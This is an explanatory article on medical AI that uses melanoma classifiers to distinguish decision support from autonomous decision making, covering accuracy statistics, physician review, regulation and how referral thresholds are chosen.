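# Decision support and decision making in medical AI, with melanoma detection as the main example

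## How a suspicious mole is judged, and what an AI system adds

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) consists of computer programs that do part of a clinician's work on a case, such as scoring an image, suggesting a diagnosis, recommending a treatment or finding documents relevant to a question. The result a program gives for a case is its output. In decision support, a physician reviews the case behind each output and can change the result before it takes effect. If outputs take effect without this review, the program is being used for decision making, also called autonomous use. The same program can be used in either way.

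Melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells, is a useful case for studying the difference between decision support and decision making. Møllersen, Kirchesch and colleagues (2015) explain in *Computer-Aided Decision Support for Melanoma Detection Applied on Melanocytic and Nonmelanocytic Skin* that patients usually survive if surgeons remove a melanoma early, that survival is poor once the cancer has spread, and that early melanomas resemble harmless moles. A missed melanoma can spread, and a harmless mole mistaken for melanoma can lead to unnecessary surgery. Several people normally share the work of avoiding these mistakes.

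### From the referral to the pathologist's report

In England, a general practitioner (GP) is usually the first to assess a suspicious mole, scoring it on a weighted seven-point checklist. Primary Care Notebook's *NICE urgent referral guidance for suspected malignant melanoma* assigns two points each to a change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour, and one point each to a diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation. At three points, the GP should refer the patient urgently for an appointment within two weeks. A mole that has grown and now measures 8 mm across scores three points. If the GP reassures the patient instead, the assessment ends there unless the patient comes back.

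*Quality statement 2* from NICE, which advises the English health service on care and technology, sets a standard of confirming or ruling out cancer within 28 days of referral. Depending on the district, the patient either sees a dermatologist in person or goes to a photography appointment, where a nurse, healthcare assistant or medical photographer takes pictures for a dermatologist to judge remotely (teledermatology). The dermatologist's main instrument is the dermoscope, a lighted magnifying lens that shows skin structures invisible to the naked eye. A camera can be fitted with the same lens.

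The dermatologist makes the second decision, and can discharge the patient, have a surgeon remove the mole, or monitor it. Patient.info's *Malignant melanoma of skin* describes monitoring for an atypical mole that does not need excision yet, where the dermatologist photographs the mole and reviews it after three months. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person can also examine the rest of the skin and may find a lesion nobody asked about, but clinical experts told NICE that services currently lack the capacity for full-body examinations.

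If the mole is removed, a pathologist makes the third decision. Laboratories should submit the entire lesion for examination and section it at 3 mm intervals, according to Right Decisions, a guidance site of the Scottish health service. The pathologist's report settles the diagnosis, and studies of dermatologists and AI systems use it as the correct answer. The report is not fully independent, because pathologists in routine practice typically know what the dermatologist thought, as Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*. More importantly, a mole that isn't removed never gets a pathologist's report, so if the GP or dermatologist wrongly clears a melanoma, nobody learns of it until the patient returns.

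Few referred moles turn out to be dangerous. According to NICE, dermatology services in the UK receive 1.2 million referrals a year from primary care. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of these prove to be skin cancer, or roughly 43,000 cancers among 720,000 patients. NHS England's *Skin cancer timed diagnostic pathway* (2018) reports around 15,000 new melanomas in England in 2018, some 7% of all skin cancers, and not all of them came through the urgent route. The years and territories do not match exactly, but melanoma probably accounts for about two in a hundred urgent referrals, or fewer. A 2021 national review found 659 consultant dermatologists in post in England and 159 full-time vacancies. Dermatologists are therefore scarce, and most of their urgent work is examining lesions that are not cancer. Hospitals hope to hand part of this work to AI systems.

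### What an image classifier takes in and puts out

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a score or a category. Most classifiers for skin lesions are convolutional neural networks, which pass small numerical filters over the image in successive layers. The early layers detect edges and patches of colour, and the later ones detect larger patterns. During training, an algorithm adjusts the filters on thousands of images with known diagnoses so that the network's results match those diagnoses as closely as possible.

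AI products present their results in different ways. Two classifiers from the firm FotoFinder give a score between 0 and 1 and treat 0.5 or more as melanoma. DERM, used in several English hospitals, names one of seven classes, among them melanoma, two other common skin cancers and "benign". Mole Expert, an older commercial program, gives a number from −5 to 5. DEXI, a recent system, scores a lesion from 0 to 10 and lists the features, such as asymmetry or colour, that contributed to the score. HealthDay's *AI Tool Trained on Dermoscopy Images Helps ID Skin Cancer* (2026) reports a test of DEXI at the Mayo Clinic on 261 lesions, only 14 of which were melanomas. Harmless lesions scored 2.5 on average, melanomas 6.0 and other skin cancers 7.8. When scores above 3.0 counted as suspicious, DEXI flagged 93.7% of the cancers and cleared 75% of the harmless lesions.

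Jenny Link, a dermatologist on the study, said in HealthDay's *AI Tool Helps Doctors Spot Skin Cancer* (2026) that she used to look at a patient's score and "wouldn't know exactly what to do with the number". The number is hard to use partly because it leaves out relevant information. DEXI does not use the patient's age, medication or history of melanoma. A single photograph cannot show that a mole has grown, which is worth two points on the GP's checklist, or that it feels different. Some lesions cannot be judged by a classifier at all. NICE found that researchers studying DERM had to exclude between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions because they were covered by hair or were on a palm, a sole, a nail or a mucous membrane, among other reasons.

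### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

The two percentages for DEXI are sensitivity, the share of cancers that a test flags, and specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it clears. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared lesions that are harmless. The following invented counts describe a classifier that judges 1,000 referred moles, 20 of them melanomas.

| | Melanoma | Harmless | Total |
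|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the mole | 16 | 245 | 261 |
| System clears the mole | 4 | 735 | 739 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%. Specificity is 735/980, or 75%. The negative predictive value is 735/739, or 99.5%, which sounds like near-certainty, yet the system has missed one melanoma in five. The reason is that there were so few melanomas to miss. Someone who tossed a coin over each mole would clear about 490 harmless ones and 10 melanomas, for a negative predictive value of 98%. In general, if *p* is the share of melanomas among the lesions,

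negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − *p*) / [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*].

When *p* is close to zero, the last term almost vanishes, whatever the sensitivity, and the negative predictive value approaches 100%. If the same classifier assesses 1,000 moles of which 400 are melanomas, its negative predictive value drops to 450/530, or 85%, although it distinguishes melanomas from benign moles as well as before. A negative predictive value therefore means little unless the reader knows how common melanoma was in the group.

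Negative predictive value also doesn't show how many lesions a system clears. Møllersen and colleagues tested their own program, Nevus Doctor, on 870 excised lesions, of which 145 were cancers or precancers. They set it to catch 95% of the melanomas. The negative predictive value was 98%, here mainly because the program missed only two lesions, both melanomas still confined to the top layer of the skin. But specificity was 12%. The program cleared fewer than 90 of some 725 harmless lesions and flagged the rest, so a dermatologist who relied on it would have saved very little work.

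### How accurate the systems are

Older accuracy figures are suspect because many developers tested their programs on the pictures they had used to build them, or on curated collections. Møllersen and colleagues describe a system with 100% sensitivity and 85% specificity on its training images, but only 9% specificity on an independent set. Prospective studies, which collect images and assessments as patients come to the clinic, give a better idea of what to expect.

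In a March 2026 meta-analysis in *JAMA Dermatology*, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues pooled 11 such studies, with more than 2,500 patients. Every study used dermoscopy. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 78.6% (67.5–88.1) | 75.2% (63.3–84.3) |
| AI alone | 80.9% (63.6–94.5) | 75.6% (64.5–85.6) |

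The two are about equal on these figures, and the difference is far too small to rank them. But this doesn't show that they are interchangeable, because the intervals are wide enough to allow a difference of ten points or more. Results also vary widely between studies, with sensitivities for AI from 16.4% to 100%. The pooled values are averages of ten results for each side. The ten AI results come from only five studies, and four of them concern a single product, DERM, in two versions at two clinics. Only one study measured the sensitivity and specificity of dermatologists aided by an AI system's output.

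Three studies in which dermatologists and AI judged the same lesions suggest a pattern that the averages conceal: the AI had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity. In one of them, AI cleared 88.9% of the harmless lesions and caught 81.6% of the malignant ones, while dermatologists cleared 72.1% and caught 84.2%. That study included 38 melanomas, so the difference in sensitivity amounts to a single case. The largest gap in specificity, 78.8% for AI against 29.3% for dermatologists, is partly an artefact, because the study that found it counted a dermatologist's advice to excise as a diagnosis of melanoma. Still, it makes sense that dermatologists would have lower specificity, since they tend to recommend a biopsy when unsure, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed cancers.

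Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues strongly warn about the limits of their own result. Nine of the 11 studies used preselected lesions that were pigmented or already suspicious. Ordinary spots, which clinics see every day, were largely missing, and the reviewers expect that this made sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Nine studies also classified lesions only as melanoma or not melanoma, whereas dermatologists have to distinguish many conditions, including other cancers. For these reasons, the reviewers rated most of the studies at high risk of bias. They consider AI to be in an early phase of clinical validation.

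A later study used a more realistic mix of cases, though it tested readers on stored images rather than patients. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Julien Anriot and colleagues asked 652 physicians and three AI models for the exact diagnosis in 1,117 everyday cases. Experts with more than ten years of experience were right in 74.2% of cases, the best AI model in 72.2%, readers with less than three years of experience in 68.2%, and an older convolutional network in 56.7%. The best model was a foundation model, a large network that its developers first train on a broad stock of images and then adapt. Dermatology Times adds that this model had a specificity of 94% when the task was only to tell benign from malignant lesions, while the clinicians again accepted lower specificity in exchange for higher sensitivity.

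Whether a system improves on current practice also depends on whom it would assist or replace. *Skin Cancer Diagnosis by Lesion, Physician, and Examination Type*, another meta-analysis, puts the sensitivity of experienced dermatologists for melanoma at 85.7% with dermoscopy, and that of primary care physicians at 49.5%. A classifier that matched a dermatologist would therefore be a large improvement in primary care. HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026) describes a test, on 193 patients, of ten apps that patients can download themselves. None reached both 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for malignant and premalignant lesions. Two apps caught every melanoma, but their specificities were about 14%.

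### Computer aids to diagnosis before the image classifier

Physicians had computer advice long before neural networks could read photographs. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems*, a survey of the field, dates the first clinical use of such advice to 1971, when AAPhelp, a program at Leeds University, attempted to diagnose acute abdominal pain. MYCIN, from Stanford, followed in the mid-1970s. After a physician answered its questions, it diagnosed blood infections and recommended antibiotics. *The iOSC3 System* cites a source that describes MYCIN as the first convincing demonstration that a program could support clinicians by applying explicit rules.

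The most ambitious project of the decade was INTERNIST-1, at the University of Pittsburgh, which aimed to cover all of internal medicine. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) is an insider's account. The team used the published literature to write a profile of each disease, with 85 findings on average, and gave each finding two numbers. The "frequency" was how often patients with the disease show the finding, which corresponds to sensitivity. The "evoking strength" was how strongly the finding points to the disease, much like a positive predictive value (in the mole example, the share of flagged cases that really are cancers). In 1982 the team tested the program on 19 difficult published cases. It performed impressively, but it could not represent the order in which symptoms had appeared or how severe they were.

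It was also slow. A physician spent 60 to 90 minutes on one case, translating the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary, typing them in, and watching it work towards an answer. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and his colleague Fred Masarie (1990) argued that the underlying model of diagnostic support was over-ambitious, and that this helped to explain why so few physicians used the programs built on it. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the physician brings a case to the machine, answers its questions and waits for a diagnosis. Shortliffe endorsed the objection in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, although MYCIN had been his own project. He wrote that the model wasted the physician's skill as an observer and gave the user too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case. Miller adds that few clinicians lose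 all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard, so few need a machine to take over the entire diagnosis.

Their replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), let physicians ask the questions instead. They could ask which diseases resemble gout, or enter three or four findings and get a ranked list of possible diagnoses within seconds to minutes. They could also propose a diagnosis and have QMR list the findings it explained, the expected findings that were absent, and what to check next.

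The argument applies only in part to a melanoma classifier. INTERNIST-1 depended on a physician to observe the patient and type in the findings, whereas a classifier works directly from the photograph and takes almost none of the physician's time. The complaint about control applies more fully, since a bare score of 0.7 gives a dermatologist little to question. But INTERNIST-1 only gave advice, and the physician still had to decide whether to act on it.

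## Whether a physician re-examines the output

Unlike INTERNIST-1, some newer systems can clear a mole without a physician choosing to act on their advice. The criterion separating decision support from decision making applies to each kind of output separately. A kind of output counts as decision support only if a physician re-examines the case behind each such output, and can change the result, before it takes effect.

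The reviewer is a physician because the review is meant to catch wrong outputs, which requires someone who could have judged the case without the program. The physician must also look at the case, not only at the output. A dermatologist who sees only a report reading "benign, 0.12" may notice that it carries the wrong patient's name, but she cannot discover that the mole is a melanoma without seeing the mole or at least a photograph of it.

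A clearance takes effect when the clinic tells the patient that no further appointment is needed, but a recommendation to excise takes effect only when a surgeon operates. Other people can therefore stop the recommendation before the operation.

A formal right to change the result may not give a physician enough power to do so. *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey of attitudes to AI in remote emergency care, treats the ability to understand, question and disagree with a recommendation as necessary for meaningful oversight. Its respondents warned that physicians might avoid disagreeing with a system and might fear the legal consequences of an error. If a dermatologist must write a justification only when she overrules the system, she has less power to change the result than the clinic's procedure suggests.

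### The same classifier in two clinics

Suppose two clinics buy the same classifier and set it to flag any mole that scores 0.5 or more. Each photographs a mole that scores 0.2. In the first clinic, a dermatologist sees the score beside the photograph, examines the mole through a dermoscope and decides what to do. In the second, the booking software sends the patient a reassuring letter, and no physician opens the file. The first clinic uses the classifier for decision support and the second uses it for decision making.

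If a mole scores 0.8, the second clinic books an appointment with a dermatologist, who examines it. The second clinic therefore also uses the classifier for decision support, but only for flagged moles. Nobody examines the moles with low scores, and this matters most to a patient with a missed melanoma. A single label for the program, or even for the clinic, would hide this.

Other fields have similar pairs of tools. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* contrasts a tool that shows a radiologist the probability that an X-ray is abnormal with one that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without the radiologist. According to *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice*, a program that drafts text for a human to sign is a documentation aid, but it starts to look like a medical device once it writes data directly into the patient's record.

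The American Medical Association applies the same principle to the codes US physicians use to bill for their work. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, explain that the association classifies the service a patient receives, not the product, as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. A service is autonomous if the machine interprets the data and reaches a clinically meaningful conclusion without a physician's concurrent involvement. This is close to the criterion of re-examination, but the association's lowest level of autonomy includes systems that offer a diagnosis and require a physician to act on it before anything happens. Under the re-examination criterion, that use is decision support if the physician looks at the case again.

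### Accuracy, explanation, the human in the loop and responsibility

A program's accuracy can be a reason for or against having a physician re-examine its output, but it does not show whether a clinic does so. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a trial of IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In 900 patients, it had a sensitivity of 87.2%, which means it missed about one affected patient in eight, and a specificity of 90.7%. The trial led the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, to authorise the program for use without a clinician's interpretation, so no clinician re-examines its output. DEXI had a higher sensitivity in its own test, yet it provides a score for a dermatologist to weigh. The two programs detect different diseases, so these figures do not show which is better.

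Explainability means that a user can understand how a system reached its output. A dermatologist who receives only a score of 0.7 has no explanation, but she can still examine the mole with her own eyes and a dermoscope. A program could also list reassuring features alongside a clearance that nobody reads. Explanation matters more where the physician has no independent view of the case. At an FDA (1996) workshop on computer-aided diagnosis, the agency's reviewer Mark Massi raised this concern about programs that derive new measurements from the heart's electrical signal, because users might have no way to verify them.

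The phrase "human in the loop" covers more than re-examination of the output. *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare* uses it for human interaction at every step of the machine-learning process. In this sense, a dermatologist who labels training photographs is in the loop, even if she never sees the patients whose moles the finished program will assess. A nurse who photographs the moles is also in the loop, in a looser sense.

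Legal responsibility can also fall on someone who has not examined the output. A clinic could make one dermatologist answerable for every letter its software sends, including those she never opens. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* observes that in Australia the clinician's role in deciding independently about a program's recommendations helps protect developers from regulators' attention. Presumably it does so even when the clinician performs that role badly. But a physician's review does not guarantee lighter regulation. Australia's exemption for decision support software excludes programs that analyse medical images, so a mole classifier does not qualify even if a dermatologist re-examines every output.

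### Hard cases

A dermatologist who signs forty cleared cases without opening any of them has not re-examined the system's outputs. They take effect just as they would have without her, even though she is a physician with the authority to change them and the letters have not gone out yet. For those forty patients, the clinic has used the system for decision making, whatever its procedure requires.

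A physician who reads the system's report but never sees the mole is harder to classify. If the report contains a good dermoscopic photograph and she judges it for herself, she re-examines the case, though with less evidence than in the clinic, because she cannot feel the mole or compare it with the patient's others. If the report contains only a score and a suggested diagnosis, she reviews only the output. She can check that it is consistent with the referral letter, but she cannot find a melanoma that the program missed.

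A nurse's review of the cleared moles in place of a physician's is not re-examination under the strict wording of the criterion. But it would be misleading to treat a trained nurse who examines every mole and can overrule the system as no different from an unread letter. The American billing codes avoid this difficulty by referring to a "physician or other qualified health care professional". The nurse's review should be judged by whether the nurse can do what the criterion requires a physician for, which is to recognise a melanoma that the program has cleared and bring the patient in. A nurse who only checks that the photograph is in focus cannot do this.

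This question matters in practice in Australia and New Zealand, where melanographers screen patients' skin and refer suspicious lesions to dermatologists. Melanographers are imaging technicians, often with a nursing background. For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven melanographers, all with experience of AI tools. One said she had relied on the tool most when she was new, and added, "I definitely still rely on it". When someone other than a physician reviews the output, it is safer to state that person's profession and training than just to call the arrangement decision support.

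An audit after discharge does not turn decision making into decision support, because the clearance has already taken effect. If a dermatologist checks a sample of last month's clearances and finds a missed melanoma, the clinic can only recall that patient and lower its threshold for later ones. A clinic that audited every clearance the next morning, and telephoned anyone it had wrongly reassured, would protect its patients almost as well as one that reviewed each case before sending the letter. Its system would still be decision making, but the errors would last only a day.

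A review that happens only if the patient comes back is a much weaker safeguard. The patient has to notice a change, doubt the letter and ask for another appointment, and by then the physician is in effect examining a new case. A GP's reassurance has always had the same weakness, but relying on patients to return still means that they decide which outputs the physician re-examines, although they are the least able to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole.

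### Review as designed and review as practised

The forty unread cases show that the criterion can be read in two ways. A use could count as decision support if the clinic's procedure requires a physician to re-examine each output, or only if physicians actually do so. Physicians can also check more than the procedure requires, for example when a dermatologist opens cleared cases without being asked.

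Early American policy used a criterion similar to re-examination by a physician. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, the FDA's 1987 draft policy exempted computer products from registration and premarket notification if they provided an "opportunity for competent human intervention". Manufacturers of products that excluded such intervention had to notify the agency before selling them. A second draft repeated the rule in 1989. Unlike the re-examination criterion, the rule did not require the human to be a physician, and the opportunity to intervene was enough, even if no one used it.

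By the 1996 workshop, the FDA's staff were also considering how devices were used in practice. Massi discussed programs that interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. He said the agency would be less concerned about the algorithm's performance if an appropriate physician reviewed the output. But because the general clinical community used these devices, the agency routinely asked for performance statistics on every interpretation that a program could give. It seems not to have relied on an appropriate physician reviewing the output.

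In *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems*, Miller and Gardner (1997) urged the FDA to concentrate on the riskiest systems with limited opportunities for competent human intervention. They wrote for a consortium that included informatics, library and nursing organisations. Miller, a physician, had also worked on INTERNIST-1. The 1987 draft is the earliest of these statements, but the idea may well be older.

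A regulator who assesses a product before anyone has used it has to rely largely on its design, so device law in the United States and Europe starts from the manufacturer's intended use. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) explains this approach. But a patient's safety depends on how reviewers use the product in practice. To learn this, a clinic would need to record whether reviewers opened the photographs, how long they spent on them and how often they changed the result. How often they changed the result is ambiguous on its own, because reviewers may never overrule a system either because it is excellent or because they aren't checking its output.

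### How clinicians describe the role of AI

Even clinicians who do look at the output can use it in very different ways. Besides the seven melanographers, Partridge and colleagues questioned 17 dermatologists and six GPs with an interest in skin cancer, between October 2023 and February 2024. Of the 30 participants, 26 worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had used imaging technology with AI tools in research or clinical work.

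The researchers grouped the answers into five themes. One of them, the importance of good clinical judgement, ran through the other four, which are roles that AI might play. Participants respected the accuracy of some programs but stressed that a clinician considers the whole patient, who may have a hundred other lesions and a family history, rather than just the picture a program analyses.

| Role of AI | When the clinician consults it | What the clinician wants from it |
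|---|---|---|
| One tool among many | While forming a decision | One more piece of information to weigh |
| Adjunct, or "checker" | After reaching a decision | Confirmation, or a prompt to look again |
| Second opinion | When still unsure after examining the lesion | Help with a small number of doubtful cases |
| Expert guide | Before forming a decision | Direction, mainly for the inexperienced |

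In all four, the clinician makes the final decision, so when that clinician is a physician, they are all decision support as designed. They differ in how independently the clinician examines the patient. One GP, who used AI in research, described deliberate steps to ensure that clinicians examined every patient with a dermatoscope before running any AI analysis. Clinicians who work this way can compare the output with their own opinion, but the output then has little chance to improve anything. One melanographer acknowledged that the AI might catch something she had missed, "but if you've done the first part right, that shouldn't be happening". A dermatologist reported that the tool changed only their confidence.

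The expert guide has the opposite drawback, because its output has the most influence and the clinician may never form a separate view. Participants thought that inexperienced clinicians would gain the most from guidance but were the least able to recognise when it was wrong, and might never acquire that skill if they relied on the program. They thought that experienced clinicians could judge the output but had little need for it in their own eyes. One dermatologist had at first expected AI to help beginners most but had come to believe the opposite.

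Partridge and colleagues also ask what entitles a clinician to overrule a system known to be more accurate than the clinician, since clinicians ought to use the best information available. They note that accuracy is typically far better in experiments than in real clinics, which gives clinicians some reason not to defer to the system. But the criterion depends on the clinician being able to change a result, and a clinician who can do that can also make the result worse.

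The interviews are limited evidence. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, and the participants were describing trials or tools that were not approved for diagnosing melanoma from dermoscopic images. Skin cancer is also so common in Australia and New Zealand that clinicians there may feel they need less help than colleagues elsewhere. Finally, clinicians in interviews report how they believe they use a program, which may not be how they use it when they are tired.

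### The argument that AI predicts and humans judge

Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, argue that AI does not make decisions at all, a stronger position than most of these clinicians took. They divide the diagnosis of melanoma into a prediction and a judgement. The prediction is a preliminary diagnosis, such as a probability that the mole is malignant. The judgement is the final diagnosis, which the physician reaches by considering the whole patient and what is at stake. A physician working alone does both at once without noticing that they are separate. When a clinic introduces AI, the program makes the prediction and the physician makes the judgement. Göndöcs and Dörfler conclude that AI can inform a decision but cannot make one, because judgement draws on intuition, feeling and values as well as analysis.

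A photograph of a mole doesn't show how much risk the patient is willing to accept, and one of the 17 dermatologists interviewed said that even a patient's anxiety might influence the final judgement. All 17 said the physician must make the final decision and take responsibility for it, though one thought that AI might be able to take responsibility some day.

The interviews are weak evidence, however. None of the dermatologists had used AI in clinical work, and ten had not tried it at all, according to the study's table of participants (its text gives six). Their answers are therefore expectations about a technology that most of them had never used. Eleven worked at the private clinic where Göndöcs, who conducted the interviews, was operational director. The researchers also started from the stated position that AI should not replace the decision-maker, so the interviews illustrate that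 claim more than they test it.

The artificial pancreas is an awkward case for the theory. Drummond (2021), in *Between competence and warmth*, describes how the device tracks a diabetic patient's blood glucose with a sensor, calculates an insulin dose and delivers it through a pump, without a physician intervening in the choice of dose. Göndöcs and Dörfler could reply that engineers exercised judgement when they designed the device, as did the physician who prescribed it, but those judgements concerned the device as a whole, and no one judges the individual dose. Drummond expects physicians to become prescribers of such systems for routine decisions, but to keep making choices such as the move from curative to palliative care.

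The division between prediction and judgement is also open to question. Harry Burke of New York Medical College told the FDA's 1996 workshop that "a diagnosis is a prediction". If he was right, a program that names the disease has already made the diagnosis, and the physician is left to decide what to do about it.

A further objection comes from one of Göndöcs and Dörfler's own interviewees, a physician who said that if the AI indicated melanoma and the dermatologist thought the mole harmless, "I would go for safety, and I would still cut it off". This physician would examine the mole, disagree with the output and follow it anyway. In the Australian study, a dermatologist would also excise a mole that still looked suspicious after a benign output. Such caution makes sense, but it means that the AI can add excisions and hardly ever prevent one. The effect could be large. Suppose that a clinic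 excised every mole that either the dermatologist or the AI suspected, and that each performed at the pooled averages in Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues' meta-analysis. If their errors were independent, which is unrealistic, the clinic would catch about 96% of melanomas, compared with 79% for the dermatologist alone, but it would leave only 57% of harmless lesions unexcised, compared with 75%.

The argument is best taken as a fairly good description of decision support. It does not show that clinics cannot use AI for decision making. When the second clinic sends its letter of reassurance based on a score, no physician has judged that score, even if it is called a prediction.

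### "Augmented intelligence"

The American Academy of Dermatology calls its preferred arrangement "augmented intelligence". *Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (Jani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), written after the academy's annual meeting, uses the term for tools that enhance a physician's judgement without replacing it, and reserves "AI" for autonomous decision making by machines. The academy, which adopted a position statement on the subject in 2019 and revised it in 2023, wants dermatologists to focus on what they do best and leave algorithmic tasks to machines. It also asks developers to test their products in real clinics and on data that reflect the patients who will use them.

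The case for having a physician re-examine the output rests mainly on results for clinicians and programs working together. Jani and colleagues' most striking example is a prospective study by Winkler and colleagues, in which dermatologists working with a neural network caught every melanoma and improved their specificity. The study was small, its participants knew when they had the program's help, and it excluded lesions on the palms, soles and nail beds. In a 2023 primary care study, AI alone put the correct diagnosis first in 39% of cases, compared with 64% for GPs and 72% for dermatologists. A program with that record should not work alone, but it is also unclear what a dermatologist would gain from its advice.

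Jani and colleagues cite a randomised trial with mixed results. Diagnoses were more accurate overall with AI assistance, and trainees from outside dermatology benefited most. The improvement among dermatology residents was not statistically significant, and the trial also found that the first diagnosis listed was correct less often with AI assistance. This fits the dilemma the Australian clinicians described, since the people who benefit most from the program's advice are also the least able to correct it.

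The term is also too loose to establish how a clinic uses a program. Partridge and colleagues object that "augment", "assist" and "support" can refer to anything from a guide that a beginner follows to a check that an expert glances at afterwards. Jani and colleagues' list of benefits, for example, includes triage systems that direct patients to the appropriate level of care. Such triage is decision support if a dermatologist confirms each direction before the patient receives it. It is decision making if the system sends a patient home without a physician looking at the mole, even though this may give dermatologists more time for other patients.

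## How a score becomes a decision

Before a clinic can use a classifier for triage, someone must choose the score at which a mole counts as suspicious. Suppose a program gives a mole a 3% probability of being melanoma, and about three in a hundred moles with this result are in fact melanomas. To decide whether to refer the patient, a GP must also weigh the harm of a needless referral against the harm of a missed melanoma.

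### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability of melanoma, C_FP the cost of a needless referral (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed melanoma (a false negative). "Cost" covers everything bad about the mistake, including the dermatologist's time, the patient's anxiety and, for a missed melanoma, possibly a death. If the GP refers the patient, she is wrong only if the mole is harmless, so the expected cost of referring is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If she sends the patient home, she is wrong only if the mole is a melanoma, and the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Referral is the better choice when

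*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The referral threshold depends only on how bad a missed melanoma is relative to a needless referral. A GP who considers a missed melanoma 50 times as bad has a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%, and refers a patient whose mole has a 3% probability of being melanoma. A colleague who considers it 20 times as bad has a threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8%, and sends the same patient home.

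Among a thousand such patients, 30 have melanoma and 970 do not. Referring them all means 970 needless referrals, while sending them all home means 30 missed melanomas. The first GP considers those 30 missed melanomas as bad as 1,500 needless referrals, and her colleague considers them as bad as 600. A better classifier would leave fewer moles between 2% and 4.8%, but its scores would not be enough to determine which GP is right about the moles that remain there.

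The rule is a simplification because it allows only two actions, although a dermatologist can also monitor a mole, and it treats the harm of a needless referral as fixed, although in a full clinic each one may delay someone else's diagnosis. Few clinicians could say how many times worse a missed melanoma is than a needless referral, but any threshold implies a ratio between the two harms. The two FotoFinder programs classify a mole as melanoma if it scores 0.5 or more. If their scores were true probabilities, that threshold would imply that a missed melanoma is no worse than a false alarm, which hardly anyone would accept.

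Scores are often not probabilities, however. A DEXI score of 3 out of 10 does not mean a 30% chance of cancer. To apply the rule, a clinician needs to know what share of lesions with a given score are malignant.

### A cut-off for DEXI

In the Mayo Clinic's study of DEXI, researchers tried to make such a score usable. They looked back at 178 patients who had had total-body photography and at least one biopsy, and proposed 3.0 as the score above which a dermatologist might prefer a biopsy to monitoring. Link, who had not known what to do with the score, said in a Mayo Clinic news release quoted by HealthDay that she could now use it as one more piece of data when choosing between the two.

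The cut-off still needs testing on other patients. According to Infobae's *Cómo funciona la herramienta con IA que podría ser clave para detectar* (2026), the researchers derived it from the difference in scores between the study's own benign and malignant lesions, which tends to make accuracy look better than it will be elsewhere. The cut-off is also for skin cancer in general. The study included 65 other skin cancers and only 14 melanomas, so the sensitivity of about 94% mostly reflects the other cancers. UA.News' *Mayo Clinic assesses AI for skin biopsy decisions* adds that DEXI was less accurate on early melanomas and severely atypical moles.

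*External Validation and Characterization of a Convolutional Neural Network* (Serra-García, Ferrera and colleagues, 2026) compares three cut-offs in a larger test in Barcelona, using images from 423 high-risk patients. One of the researchers works for Canfield, DEXI's manufacturer. The table covers only melanomas and ordinary moles, and some of its counts are converted from the study's percentages.

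| DEXI threshold | Melanomas flagged, of 117 | Harmless moles flagged, of 2,878 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 75 | 236 | 64.1% | 91.8% |
| 2.5 | 91 | 389 | 77.8% | 86.5% |
| 1.5 | 102 | 775 | 87.2% | 73.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 3.5 to 2.5 detects 16 more melanomas and adds 153 false alarms, about 10 per additional melanoma. Lowering it again to 1.5 detects another 11 melanomas, with 35 more false alarms for each. Of these three settings, a dermatologist who accepts up to 20 false alarms per additional melanoma should choose 2.5, and one who accepts up to 50 should choose 1.5, although both use the same program. These ratios apply only to this group, in which about 4% of the moles were melanomas. If melanomas were half as common, there would be roughly twice as many false alarms for each additional melanoma detected.

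At a threshold of 2.5, DEXI flagged 89.8% of all skin cancers in the Barcelona study but only 77.8% of melanomas. Melanoma is also the worst of the common skin cancers to miss. A threshold that suits skin cancers in general is therefore likely to be too high for melanoma.

### Devices that print the decision

A device that outputs only "refer" or "discharge" has already applied a threshold, which reflects a value judgement by whoever set it. That judgement still matters when a physician re-examines the case, because it affects the advice she compares with her own opinion. The GP's seven-point checklist also has a threshold, at three points, but the GP can see whether a mole scored two points or none.

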